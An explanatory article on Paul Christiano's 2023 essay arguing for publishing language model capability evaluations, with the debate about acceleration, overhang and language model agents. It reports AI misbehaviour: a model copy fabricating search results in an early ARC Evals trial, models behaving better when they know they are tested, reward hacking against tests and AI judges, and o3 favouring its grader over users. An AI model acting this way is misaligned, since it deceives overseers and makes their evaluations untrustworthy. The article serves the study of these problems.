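# Paul Christiano's 2023 case for sharing information about language model capabilities

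## Christiano's post and the question it addressed

Groups that test AI systems for dangerous abilities have to decide how much of what they find to publish. Their findings can help developers and governments prepare, but may also help people build stronger systems sooner. On 31 July 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in the essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that they should generally publish. The essay appeared on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two connected websites where many people who worry about advanced AI publish and argue.

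Christiano had a direct interest in the answer because in 2023 he headed the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, had to make this decision. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they rate highly. OpenAI later used the method in ChatGPT.

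### ARC Evals and language model agents

In 2023 ARC Evals was a small team led by Elizabeth Barnes, with Christiano as an adviser and Anthropic and OpenAI as partners. Late that year it left ARC to become an independent nonprofit, now called METR. The team mainly tested for "autonomous replication", the ability of an AI system to survive on a rented server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Barnes started there because she thought many of the plausible catastrophes involving the next few generations of models would include this stage. Even the most capable public models of the time seemed unable to complete fairly basic steps towards it. The team did not regard that result as robust, partly because it had not yet given the models extra training to fix their weaknesses.

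A language model on its own only produces text, so the testers first have to turn it into a language model agent, or LM agent. They write a program, called the scaffolding, that runs the model in a loop. The scaffolding sends the model a task and a description of the tools it may use. Each time the model replies with an action, the scaffolding carries it out and sends back the result. If an action could do harm in the real world, a person makes up a plausible result instead.

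In one early trial of the loop, Barnes's team asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, to improve its own scaffolding by adding an indicator of how much more text the model could take in before reaching its limit. The model could run code on the server, "reason" in writing, or delegate a subtask to a fresh copy of itself. It delegated the job of finding where the code already dealt with that limit. The copy searched the file and saved the output to its notes, which were blank because the search had found nothing. It then opened the notes, wrote that it had found matches, and made up a summary, which went back to the original copy as the answer.

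When an agent fails like this, the testers look for the point where it went wrong, adjust the prompts a little and try again. They need to, since a failure may come from a clumsy set-up and reveal little about the model. But anyone who evaluates an agent carefully also learns something about how to build a better one, and so can anyone who reads a full account of the evaluation.

### Information hazards

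This kind of problem is usually called an information hazard, or infohazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined it as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Several of Bostrom's categories apply to the evaluation of AI agents. A "data hazard" lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen; the working code of a strong agent might count as a mild case. An "idea hazard" can arise without details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible makes others more likely to try to repeat it, as with the first nuclear bomb. An "attention hazard" can arise even from facts already in the open literature, when someone points out which of them matter. A published test result could draw attention to a product idea in the same way. This worry had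 some basis in 2023. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* reports that the creator of Auto-GPT, a popular early agent, said a description of the team's tests had inspired him.

Bostrom catalogued the ways knowledge can do harm, but he deliberately left open how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits, so his catalogue doesn't settle whether to publish. Christiano's essay attempts that comparison for one kind of knowledge. He was also arguing against the team's cautious default from earlier in 2023, which was to keep the capabilities and techniques it discovered to itself.

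### What Christiano claimed

Christiano's core claim is that sharing information about what existing machine learning systems can and cannot do, especially LM agents, "significantly reduces risks from powerful AI". He grants that the information may increase the amount or quality of investment in machine learning generally, or in LM agents in particular, but he thinks the benefit outweighs this hazard.

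The claim covers four kinds of information:

- tasks for testing LM agents, and frameworks for running the tests;
- the results that particular agents achieved;
- qualitative discussion of what agents do well and badly;
- details of agent design that may improve slightly on the state of the art, so far as it is hard to separate them from the results.

Most of the controversy is about the last item. Christiano includes design details that accompany an evaluation, but not every technique that makes agents stronger. His list also leaves out methods for training more powerful underlying models. One reader took away a looser rule than the essay states, which was that it is bad to share training techniques for base models but good to share evaluations, their results, and scaffolding and prompting techniques that draw more ability out of an existing model.

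He also does not recommend building better agents to make the world safer. He tentatively guesses that improvements in agent design do slightly more good than harm, because of how LM agents work. But he would hesitate to speed up agents on purpose, and he would "strongly discourage" anyone from doing so as a safety strategy, because researchers who want more capable AI will look for these improvements anyway and a safety researcher who joins them adds very little. Given his view of agents, he does not see it as much of a drawback if publishing an evaluation happens to make them a bit better.

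Christiano is mostly concerned here with AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and gain power over people. He chose this risk because of his audience. He had heard mainly from people worried about takeover that measuring the general capabilities of language models might do active harm.

### Caveats and revisions

Christiano wrote the essay because the ARC Evals team asked him to set out his views in public, though he was speaking only for himself. He believed the team was broadly sympathetic but wanted a wider and more thorough discussion before it changed its practice. He warned that the essay was not a complete or convincing argument for his beliefs. He aimed to make it about as clear as the arguments against sharing, most of which, he observed, nobody had laid out explicitly. He expected disagreement, particularly from effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the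 most good with limited resources and has put a lot of money and people into AI safety.

Christiano had helped to start ARC Evals, so a reader might suspect him of reasoning backwards from a project he already liked. He raises this suspicion himself, noting how conveniently all his considerations point the same way. He answers that he encouraged the team to evaluate dangerous capabilities, and LM agents in particular, because he already thought the benefits easily outweighed the harms. That is a fair account of how a person comes to back a project, but it doesn't show that his original judgement was right, which he has to do in the rest of the essay.

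On 1 August, the day after the essay appeared, Christiano added a note saying that ARC Evals had just described some of its work on GPT-4 and on Claude, Anthropic's model. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, with Christiano as last author, was what ARC Evals called its first public report. His note points out that the team left out material including transcripts and the details of the agents, and says he believes it should eventually be considerably more liberal in sharing such material. The essay therefore argues for more openness than ARC Evals was practising at the time.

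He made another change in response to Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka objected that developers would probably come to train agents end to end, rewarding the final outcome on complicated tasks, and that such agents would be hard to oversee. Christiano reworded his opening section to clarify that he was talking about understanding LM agents and engineering better scaffolding, and did not mean to praise progress in end-to-end training.

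LessWrong's moderators later "curated" the essay, selecting it for a wider readership. The moderator who curated it praised it for laying out legible arguments in a field where convincing experiments are scarce, and hoped that later discussion would turn to specifics. Christiano conceded in the comments that it was "not a very well-constructed post". It opens with the case that LM agents are relatively safe, then discusses the value of understanding capabilities and weighs it against the drawbacks of faster progress. In the last section, he answers procedural objections, such as the worry about small groups acting against the consensus, and concludes that best estimates of the benefits and drawbacks should settle the matter. He thought that everything after the opening section was probably more important and should perhaps have come first, though he added that other people thought the opening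 section mattered most.

### The January essay on RLHF

Christiano had used this style of argument six months earlier. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his years of work at OpenAI against the charge that it had done net harm. Critics argued that RLHF made language models more useful and profitable, and so hastened the arrival of dangerous ones. Publishing evaluations raises the same worry about acceleration, which means making powerful AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would.

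Christiano replied that RLHF was not yet very important commercially. He said that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that somebody was bound to develop RLHF as it grew more valuable. He also argued that holding it back would create an overhang, meaning untapped capability that a little extra work could release quickly. People would underestimate AI systems for longer, and progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

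OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two months earlier, and several safety researchers thought it odd to call RLHF commercially minor at that point. Conjecture, an AI safety company, published a reply. In the comments, Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, that it had set off a race between Microsoft and Google, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano called the figure unreasonable. He argued that ChatGPT made such an impression because the public had not noticed how good language models already were, and that people would soon have noticed anyway, probably with GPT-4. He also complained that if people credit each famous product and decision with an effect this large, the effects add up to far more than the variation there is to explain.

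Habryka and Christiano resolved part of their disagreement by comparing assumptions. Habryka was measuring his $10 billion against total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano thought it had done so by one to four weeks, while Habryka's figure was closer to eight to sixteen. Habryka was at least as worried about effects that this estimate left out, namely that more large companies would be in the race and that regulation would be harder.

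Both sides were guessing, and the exchange could not show whose guess was better. Habryka found some support in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to insult and threaten its users. He believed the model had been tuned without RLHF, and took its behavior as a sign that RLHF had been worth a great deal commercially. That reading depended on an outsider's inference about how Microsoft had trained the system.

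The July essay reuses much of the January one, including the overhang argument, the expectation that others would make the same advances anyway, and the complaint about effects that add up to too much. A reader who thought in January that Christiano underrated acceleration had no particular reason to trust his July estimate.

### Two independent reasons

One commenter remarked that a person could doubt the opening section on LM agents, accept the section on the value of understanding capabilities, and still favour publishing a good deal. Christiano agreed, and restated his case as two independent reasons for being comfortable with sharing, either of which he said is "sufficient to carry the day". The first is that spreading knowledge of AI capabilities is good in general, because it helps society handle the risk more than it speeds up progress. The second is that certain improvements in LM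 agents are good, or at least harmless, so the main side effect of publishing is not a concern.

An opponent would then have to defeat both arguments, although they are not equally strong. The argument from LM agents rests on Christiano's tentative guess that improving agents is good on balance. It also covers only information whose main effect is on agents, which excludes a result that persuades an investor to pay for a larger model. The argument from understanding applies more widely, and his case depends mainly on it, which fits his remark that he had put his sections in the wrong order. The two arguments are not fully independent, though. If better agents turn out to be dangerous, publishing does more harm, and the value of understanding has to outweigh that additional harm as well.

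Habryka's position shows that the division is real. He rejected Christiano's opening section because he thought the fastest route to capable agents was among the worst ways AI could develop. But he still guessed that sharing information about what language models can do is good overall.

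## Does sharing capability information reduce risk more than it speeds up AI?

Habryka could favour publishing without trusting LM agents because Christiano's main argument does not depend on how people build AI. Christiano weighed the benefit of better preparation against the harm of faster progress, and guessed that the benefit was five to ten times as large.

### How better knowledge could lower risk

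A lab decides how much to spend on security partly by estimating how much harm a thief could do with a stolen model. If it underestimates what its current model and immediate successors can do, it will spend too little, even if it is trying to be careful. Christiano also expected evidence to reach labs through their own staff, because researchers inside and outside the labs influence each other's views of how serious the risk is. Once everyone knows that a model can do something dangerous, companies have a harder time defending a decision to skip precautions.

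Christiano thought governments react largely to dangerous capabilities. An obvious disaster, such as an AI system taking over a data centre, would get their attention without evaluators' help. Short of that, he expected information about capabilities to be very important for policy, and more important there than for investment or researchers' interest. His argument depends heavily on that comparison, but he gives no example of it.

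Even a lab that tests its models and builds safeguards can fail by misjudging a model. For example, it might wrongly believe that the model can't tell a test from real use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) has since described AI systems as typically aware that someone is testing them, and as behaving better when they know this. A lab that didn't know this would expect a model that behaved well in a test to keep behaving well afterwards. The knowledge is useful for safety and gives little help to anyone who wants to build a stronger model, so it is about the best case for publishing.

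Christiano expected these benefits to be largest in the few years after 2023, when he thought most of the risk came from humanity being taken by surprise. He also thought people with very different views should agree that measurement is valuable. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, often describes catastrophes in which people greatly underestimate a model, though Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky would still oppose sharing capability information.

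Christiano estimates that realistic improvements in understanding could cut risk by "tens of percent" in total. He says the effect is hard to quantify because nobody has a good way to measure how much understanding has increased. The estimate also depends on labs and governments acting on what they learn, and Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, doubted that they would.

### Why Christiano expected little acceleration

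Information about capabilities can speed up AI in two ways. People who had underestimated the models may invest more, and researchers who see exactly where models fail may work more effectively. Christiano thought the effect on investment was larger, because recent progress had come mostly from bigger models and more efficient training, neither of which had required a detailed picture of what models could do.

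Christiano expected the extra investment to speed up AI less than people might fear. Many people were already trying to scale up AI as fast as they could and were running short of chips, money and trained scientists, so adding more enthusiasts would bring diminishing returns. Progress also depends on hardware, commercial demand and the supply of good ideas, so no single factor can account for much of its speed. He thought risk, by contrast, depended unusually heavily on how well people understood these systems.

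Christiano also argued that publication mainly informs outsiders. People who work with language models daily already have a good sense of what the models can do, and the people pushing hardest for progress seem to need published evaluations least. This is plausible, but investors are outsiders too. A clear public result could persuade a minister to regulate AI and a fund manager to invest in it, and we can't tell from the argument which of them would respond more strongly.

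The answer depends partly on whether ideas would spread anyway. Christiano's example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Several people found the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before training the model. Conjecture disagreed in its reply to his January essay, saying that a small circle around the game AI Dungeon had known the technique for a few years before it became widely known, and that this delay had drastically slowed progress. Christiano answered that the technique caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it. He asked which important product had depended on training models to use it, and said that ChatGPT had not.

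Chain of thought has since become much more important than that answer implied. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists test-time compute, which includes letting a model reason longer before it answers, as one of four drivers of progress. This supports Conjecture's view of the idea's value, but it doesn't settle the disputed point of whether earlier publicity would have made the labs exploit it sooner.

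Christiano calls his five-to-ten ratio of benefits to harms a "wild guess". He also says in passing that his estimate would be only a "15-30% reduction", but never explains what would be reduced. The figure can't just be the inverse of his ratio, which would be 10 to 20 per cent. In January, he and Habryka had differed by a factor of roughly four to eight over how much ChatGPT sped up AI. A disagreement that large about the harms of publishing would remove most of the margin between benefits and harms.

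### The overhang arithmetic

Christiano thinks speeding up AI does only a little harm, partly because of the overhang argument from his January essay. Early investment uses up the easy improvements and the available chips, so progress is slower later, which makes up for some of the lost time. Time is more useful at that stage because researchers can study dangerous systems directly and governments are paying attention.

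Suppose that publishing something speeds up AI progress by one day now, but slower progress later gives back *r* days. If each later day is worth *v* present days, the net gain is *rv* − 1 present days. For language model agents, Christiano guessed that *r* was 0.5, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9, and that *v* was about 2 and in many cases much more.

| Assumption | *r* | *v* | Net gain in present days |
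|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's central guesses | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| No time comes back | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Most of the time comes back | 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 |
| Later time is worth more | 0.5 | 4 | +1 |

Under Christiano's central guesses, the gains and losses from sharing capability information are exactly equal. He also says that losing one day now and getting back half a day later would "probably be a positive trade", which requires a later day to be worth more than twice as much as a day now (*v* above 2). He does expect this for policy work. He thought a day of it in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected its value to double several more times.

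The value of *r* also depends on which kind of progress speeds up. Christiano notes in a footnote that if everything speeds up by one day, powerful AI arrives one day sooner with no later slowdown to offset it, so the average *r* across all kinds of progress must be zero. Neglected areas, such as LM agents in 2023, are above average because other people would have rushed into them later anyway. He puts *r* well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware, meaning that faster progress there also speeds up later progress. This matters for evaluations because he expects them to speed up AI mainly by attracting investment. The overhang argument applies if the new money goes to software or existing chips, but the reverse holds if it pays for new chip factories.

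Christiano illustrates the general idea with a thought experiment in which humanity trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. He thinks the world would be safer because AI would already be using a much larger share of the world's computers. Further scaling would then have been slow, expensive and easier to regulate, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, might run several times more slowly. He thinks this slowdown would have been worth more than the preparation society did from 2012 to 2022.

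In his comments on Conjecture's reply, Christiano guessed that faster AI progress had changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, and in July 2023 he still thought it was harmful on balance. The overhang argument therefore reduces the harm from publishing but doesn't eliminate it, so the case for sharing still depends on the benefits of understanding language model capabilities.

### Objections to the estimate

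Conjecture's main worry was that small gains compound. It argued that progress looks exponential for a long time, so a slight push early on can bring catastrophe much closer. But if capability doubles every *T* months and someone suddenly doubles it today, every later level arrives just *T* months early, even though the gap in capability keeps growing. An alignment researcher noted in the comments that moving an exponential to where it would have been in a year brings a milestone forward by exactly a year.

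Another commenter, who shared Conjecture's caution, agreed about the exponential but thought a different curve, perhaps a hyperbolic one, might give another result. On a hyperbolic curve, doubling capability saves more time if it happens early, but an early doubling also equals more years of ordinary progress. Whenever the rate of growth depends only on the current level, a one-year head start stays one year long. It could grow only by bringing in resources that would not otherwise have arrived. Christiano had heard people claim that momentum works this way, but said he hadn't seen anyone lay the claim out.

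The alignment researcher who had corrected the claim about exponentials also objected to Conjecture's graph, in which the "small increase" brought catastrophe forward by a third to a half of the remaining time. The researcher thought an effect that large might require getting GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's computing budget. In a separate comment, Christiano estimated that the harm from accelerating capabilities was between 1 and 10 per cent of the value of safety research, and probably nearer 1. Conjecture also argued that the accelerations would add up if every safety researcher reasoned as Christiano did. Both the accelerations and the benefits would add up, so the ratio between them would change only if one grew faster than the other.

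A reader of the July essay found a more serious gap. The overhang argument assumes that there will be a chance to use the returned time later, but this reader thought there was a real chance that the next big jump in capabilities would itself be catastrophic. If that jump is fatal with probability *p*, the returned days arrive only with probability 1 − *p*, and the net gain becomes (1 − *p*)*rv* − 1. With Christiano's central guesses, this equals −*p*, so any risk of a fatal jump makes the net gain negative instead of zero. If *v* is 4, the net gain stays positive until *p* reaches one half.

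Christiano's essay partly answers this question. It argues that if existing models could already transform the world with the right agent design, noticing that would be overwhelmingly important, because people could slow down before building anything stronger. This is a good reason to look for hidden capabilities, but a weaker reason to publish methods for eliciting them. Several generations of models have appeared since 2023 without an AI takeover, so the assumption held for the jumps he was writing about, but each new generation needs its own estimate of *p*.

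Another commenter proposed first asking a simpler question, whether people would have tried the same thing anyway. His example was ChaosGPT, an Auto-GPT agent that a user had told to destroy humanity. He argued that someone was bound to try this once the tools were public, so it would have been good for evaluators to try something similar first, carefully, in a controlled setting. Building a better ChaosGPT than any user would have built is much harder to justify. By this standard, sharing test results for a model that is already public is easier to justify than sharing a new agent design. The commenter admitted that nobody knows in advance exactly what others will try. He also warned against every major lab building something only because it expects the others to.

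Emery-Xu, Park and Trager studied that kind of rivalry with a game-theoretic model. Two developers race for a technology that gives the winner a large advantage, and each can cut corners on safety to improve its chances. In different versions of the model, the developers know neither capability level, only their own, or both. A parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably the more capable developer wins. When it is zero, each developer is equally likely to win whatever it does.

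When decisiveness is low, developers gain too little from taking risks to take any. As decisiveness rises, private information is at first the most dangerous, because a developer can wrongly believe it is behind and cut corners to catch up. Public knowledge becomes the most dangerous only in highly decisive races, where two developers who know they are level will each take risks to gain a small lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that openness seems beneficial at least in the early and uncertain stages of a technology, but they cautioned against relying heavily on any one model, including theirs.

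The model leaves out governments and the public, and Christiano expects much of the benefit of sharing to come from them. But its warning may apply more strongly now than in 2023. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, a small lead could turn into a large one, which would make the race more decisive.

### Who has reacted to capability information since 2023

Christiano's case depends on outsiders having underestimated AI, and they did. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Many machine learning researchers were evidently outsiders too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 who had published at top conferences, the median guess was that AI would first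 solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Some well-informed people overestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

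METR's time-horizon series, which began in March 2025, is probably the best test of whether published measurements correct such errors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works.

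Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in early 2025, when METR estimated that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* (foxphilip) gives 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

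People underestimated how fast this series would rise even after it was published. Most forecasters on a panel that Todd joined in August 2025 expected the 80 per cent horizon, a stricter version of the measure, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had guessed six hours by the end of the year. He says his earlier forecasts were too low because he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and that they improved after he corrected for this at the end of 2025. So the measurements may have helped him, but only once there were more of them.

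The figures are also easy to misread. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent under every change to the analysis, while plausible errors in the human completion times could shift a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Policymakers can therefore trust the trend more than any particular number.

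METR's trend mostly describes tidy tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Readers who extrapolate this way may overestimate AI, and the benefits Christiano describes depend on their understanding it better.

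There is much less evidence on what policymakers and investors did with the chart. *The Graph That Broke the Internet* (2026), an article on an AI news site, says that it circulated in policy briefings and boardroom presentations, and foxphilip draws "policy-relevant observations" from it in an explainer. This suggests that the chart reached decision-makers, but doesn't show that it changed any of their decisions.

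The news of November 2026 has the same problem. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Newsroom America says that the study set off fears of AI improving itself without limit, and also mentions that Anthropic had just had a blockbuster stock market debut. Rapid progress would produce alarming measurements, calls for restraint and eager investors even if none of these groups read what the others published. To show that the measurements had an effect, one would need to find decisions that relied on them and would probably have been different without them.

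According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Investors, at least, have little need for a chart of task lengths when they can see sales like that, which fits Christiano's view that evaluations add little to investment. Sales were far smaller in 2023, however, and a striking test result could have influenced them more.

Developers have made the most visible use of METR's work. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) assessed whether the model could speed up AI research. It found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic published the summary in the model's system card, the document that describes its abilities and risks. Anthropic consulted outside evidence about its own model, as Christiano hoped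 labs would, but this doesn't show whether it took any precaution it would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in the November study of Anthropic's research speed, saying that publication could accelerate other developers.

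## Are language model agents a safer route to powerful AI?

Christiano worried less about helping other developers if the help would mainly improve LM agents. He thought that fears of AI takeover came mostly from scaling up "black-box optimization", in which training shapes a large system by its results and nobody can follow what happens inside. LM agents can get the same abilities with a smaller model, because the scaffolding splits the work into tasks that people understand and passes the results along in ordinary language.

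This comparison holds capability fixed. Better scaffolding around an existing model makes a more capable agent, which may well be more dangerous. Christiano claims that if the world is going to reach some level of capability anyway, getting there with smaller models and better agents will be safer.

### One task done two ways

Suppose a company wants to speed up a slow program. A decomposed agent might ask one copy of a model to find the slowest part, another to suggest changes in plain English, and others to write the code and test it. The copies learned mainly from human writing, so each tends to do what a person would do with the same request. If one suggests storing the answers to the test cases so that the program can look them up, an engineer can read the suggestion and reject it.

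The company could instead train a single system on thousands of slow programs, rewarding it whenever the measured running time falls and the tests still pass. The system can earn a high reward by storing the test answers, so training makes this behaviour more likely. This is reward hacking, scoring well on the measured objective in a way the designers did not intend. The system may still write notes as it works, but training reinforces whatever notes lead to shorter running times, whether or not an engineer can understand them.

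If the subtasks are readable, the company never has to turn its goal into a number. Christiano attributed the usual concerns about reward hacking to numerical goals. He thought an agent like Auto-GPT chose steps that a person would rate highly, and that even the models of 2023 would avoid a sub-plan that people found unacceptable.

He also thought weaker component models made deceptive alignment less likely. A deceptively aligned model has goals its developers did not intend, but behaves well in training to avoid being corrected before it can act on those goals. Christiano thought this risk depended on the complexity of whatever developers train end to end, so he preferred agents that get more of their ability from human-designed interfaces.

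Decomposition also gives overseers more steps to inspect. When a copy of the model made up its search results in the early ARC Evals trial, the testers could trace the failure to a particular step. This advantage disappears if the steps are too small to mean anything on their own, and Christiano excluded systems in which each call to the model is only a small part of a larger computation.

One commenter had already made a similar case with Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*. They started from Joe Carlsmith's estimate of roughly a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, given that artificial general intelligence arises. Carlsmith got this by multiplying four probabilities: 0.4, 0.65, 0.4 and 0.95. They argue that language agents should lower both of the 0.4s very substantially and the 0.65 moderately. Halving the two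 0.4s alone would cut the total to about 2.5 per cent. But such a reduction depends on developers building readable agents.

### Habryka's objection

Habryka leaned towards sharing capability information, but he doubted that Christiano's description fitted existing agents. He said that Auto-GPT, the best-known agent that split up its own tasks, did not actually work. *On AutoGPT*, an assessment from the same year, also found that the agent had accomplished little so far, and mentioned complaints that it lost focus and got caught in loops.

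Habryka distinguished good prompting from "factored cognition", in which one process hands a subproblem to another and uses the answer. It clearly helped to ask a model to think before answering, but he knew of no task, apart from contrived ones, on which factored cognition beat a good prompt.

Another commenter gave the example of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. Its scaffolding describes the state of the game in text, and the model writes code to control the player. Voyager did much better than Auto-GPT, and it did worse when its developers removed parts of the scaffolding. The commenter expected scaffolding to stay useful for a while, because training is expensive and somebody can usually put together a passable scaffold first. Habryka accepted the example, but wondered whether people built elaborate scaffolds only because they had no access to the model's training. He guessed that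 OpenAI would use a lot of reinforcement learning and a little scaffolding.

This is why Christiano worries about end-to-end training. Systems trained on complicated, game-like environments would still be LM agents, but nothing would ensure that their work stayed in readable pieces that people could audit.

Christiano answered that models do much better when they can think in writing, and that this ability came almost entirely from copying human reasoning. Habryka was unconvinced because Codex, OpenAI's programming model, seemed to solve most problems in one go, in a way that looked alien to him as a programmer.

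Christiano also thought the dispute had little to do with publishing, so he reworded his opening section. He argued that knowing more about scaffolding would help people who built agents from chain of thought and decomposition, but would do little for anyone training a system end to end. His argument holds if the two groups build different things. If a lab puts a model it has trained on outcomes inside a scaffold, advice about scaffolding makes that agent stronger too.

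### Rewarding an overseer's judgement

Christiano still saw a role for reinforcement learning. For about seven years he had thought the easiest path to safe AI was to use LM agents for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which AI systems do the rating that people do in RLHF. A commenter agreed that chain of thought and decomposition were the most plausible way to get from weak models to trusted superhuman ones, but asked why that wasn't a reason to rely on them instead of reinforcement learning.

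Christiano thought such agents probably couldn't compete. He proposed using chain of thought and decomposition to improve a model's performance, then training the model to produce the improved result directly. The model could learn to imitate the agent's output, but he expected imitation to hurt performance. He preferred process-based reinforcement learning, in which the reward for an action depends on an overseer's evaluation of it, not on its consequences. The overseer might first read a justification, follow a debate or consult AI assistants.

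In the slow-program example, the overseer would reward a proposed change if it looked like a sensible way to speed up the program, regardless of the measured running time. A trick that produced a false timing result would therefore earn no reward unless it also convinced the overseer.

Christiano thought this was about as safe as imitation. The commenter mostly agreed, but pointed out that when an overseer discusses a proposal with many people and AI systems, that discussion is part of the world too, and the proposal can have consequences there. The two disagreed about what to do when a model is too weak. Christiano would rather add process-based rewards to a small model than use a bigger model for imitation, whereas the commenter thought a new objective was more likely to cause trouble than a larger model. Christiano said he would quickly change his mind if process-based rewards turned out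 to increase deceptive alignment at a fixed level of capability.

A different reader saw a more immediate problem. If the overseer is itself a language model that scores proposed actions, the agent may learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a harmless case from that year. OpenAI rewarded a model for sounding "nerdy", using another model as the judge. The judge gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning them excessively. Training amplified this flaw in the judge's scoring even though nobody had rewarded a consequence in the outside world.

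Rogero also reports a more worrying experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They gave OpenAI's o3 model different beliefs about what its users, its developers and its grader preferred, then checked whose preferences it followed when these conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training progressed. A reward based on judgement therefore needs a judge that stays reliable even as the model learns to get high scores from it.

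### How the predictions turned out

Christiano and Habryka never settled on a formal bet, but between them they made enough predictions to check.

| Forecaster | Prediction in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | The gap between immediate answers and chain of thought or tool use will grow | Largely right |
| Christiano | 50% chance that decomposition helps about as much as chain of thought | Unsettled |
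| Christiano | End-to-end optimisation will add little, probably less than RLHF | Probably wrong |
| Christiano | Agents trained end to end will still work in steps that look human | Largely right |
| Christiano | Agents could reach human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking | Wrong for the agents labs built |
| Habryka | End-to-end training will make a big difference | Probably right |
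| Habryka | Chain of thought will become less faithful as reasoning moves inside the model | Mixed |

The leading labs now build reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and Todd counts this extra reasoning among the main drivers of recent progress. Christiano had allowed that a stronger model can immediately answer more of the questions that were hard for earlier models, so the gap between answering with and without a chain of thought should show up on problems near the limit of what the model can do.

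But the labs built their agents largely by the method Habryka had expected. Gui (2026) says in *Coding or Cheating?* that developers train coding agents mostly with verifiable rewards. The agent gets a software project and a description of a fault, and earns its reward if hidden tests pass at the end. Developers have made this their standard method, which suggests that it adds much more than Christiano's "at most marginal differences", though it doesn't show how much more.

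Scaffolding can still make a large difference. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the model scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's own scaffold and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's. This supports Christiano's belief that agent design matters, but it does not settle his 50 per cent prediction, because a scaffold can help without handing subtasks to separate copies of the model.

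The result also weakens his reason for being relaxed about publishing agent designs. A better scaffold raised the score of Astra, a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, by 37 percentage points. Good design advice now strengthens the labs' hybrid agents, along with whatever is unsafe about the models inside them.

### Reward hacking came early

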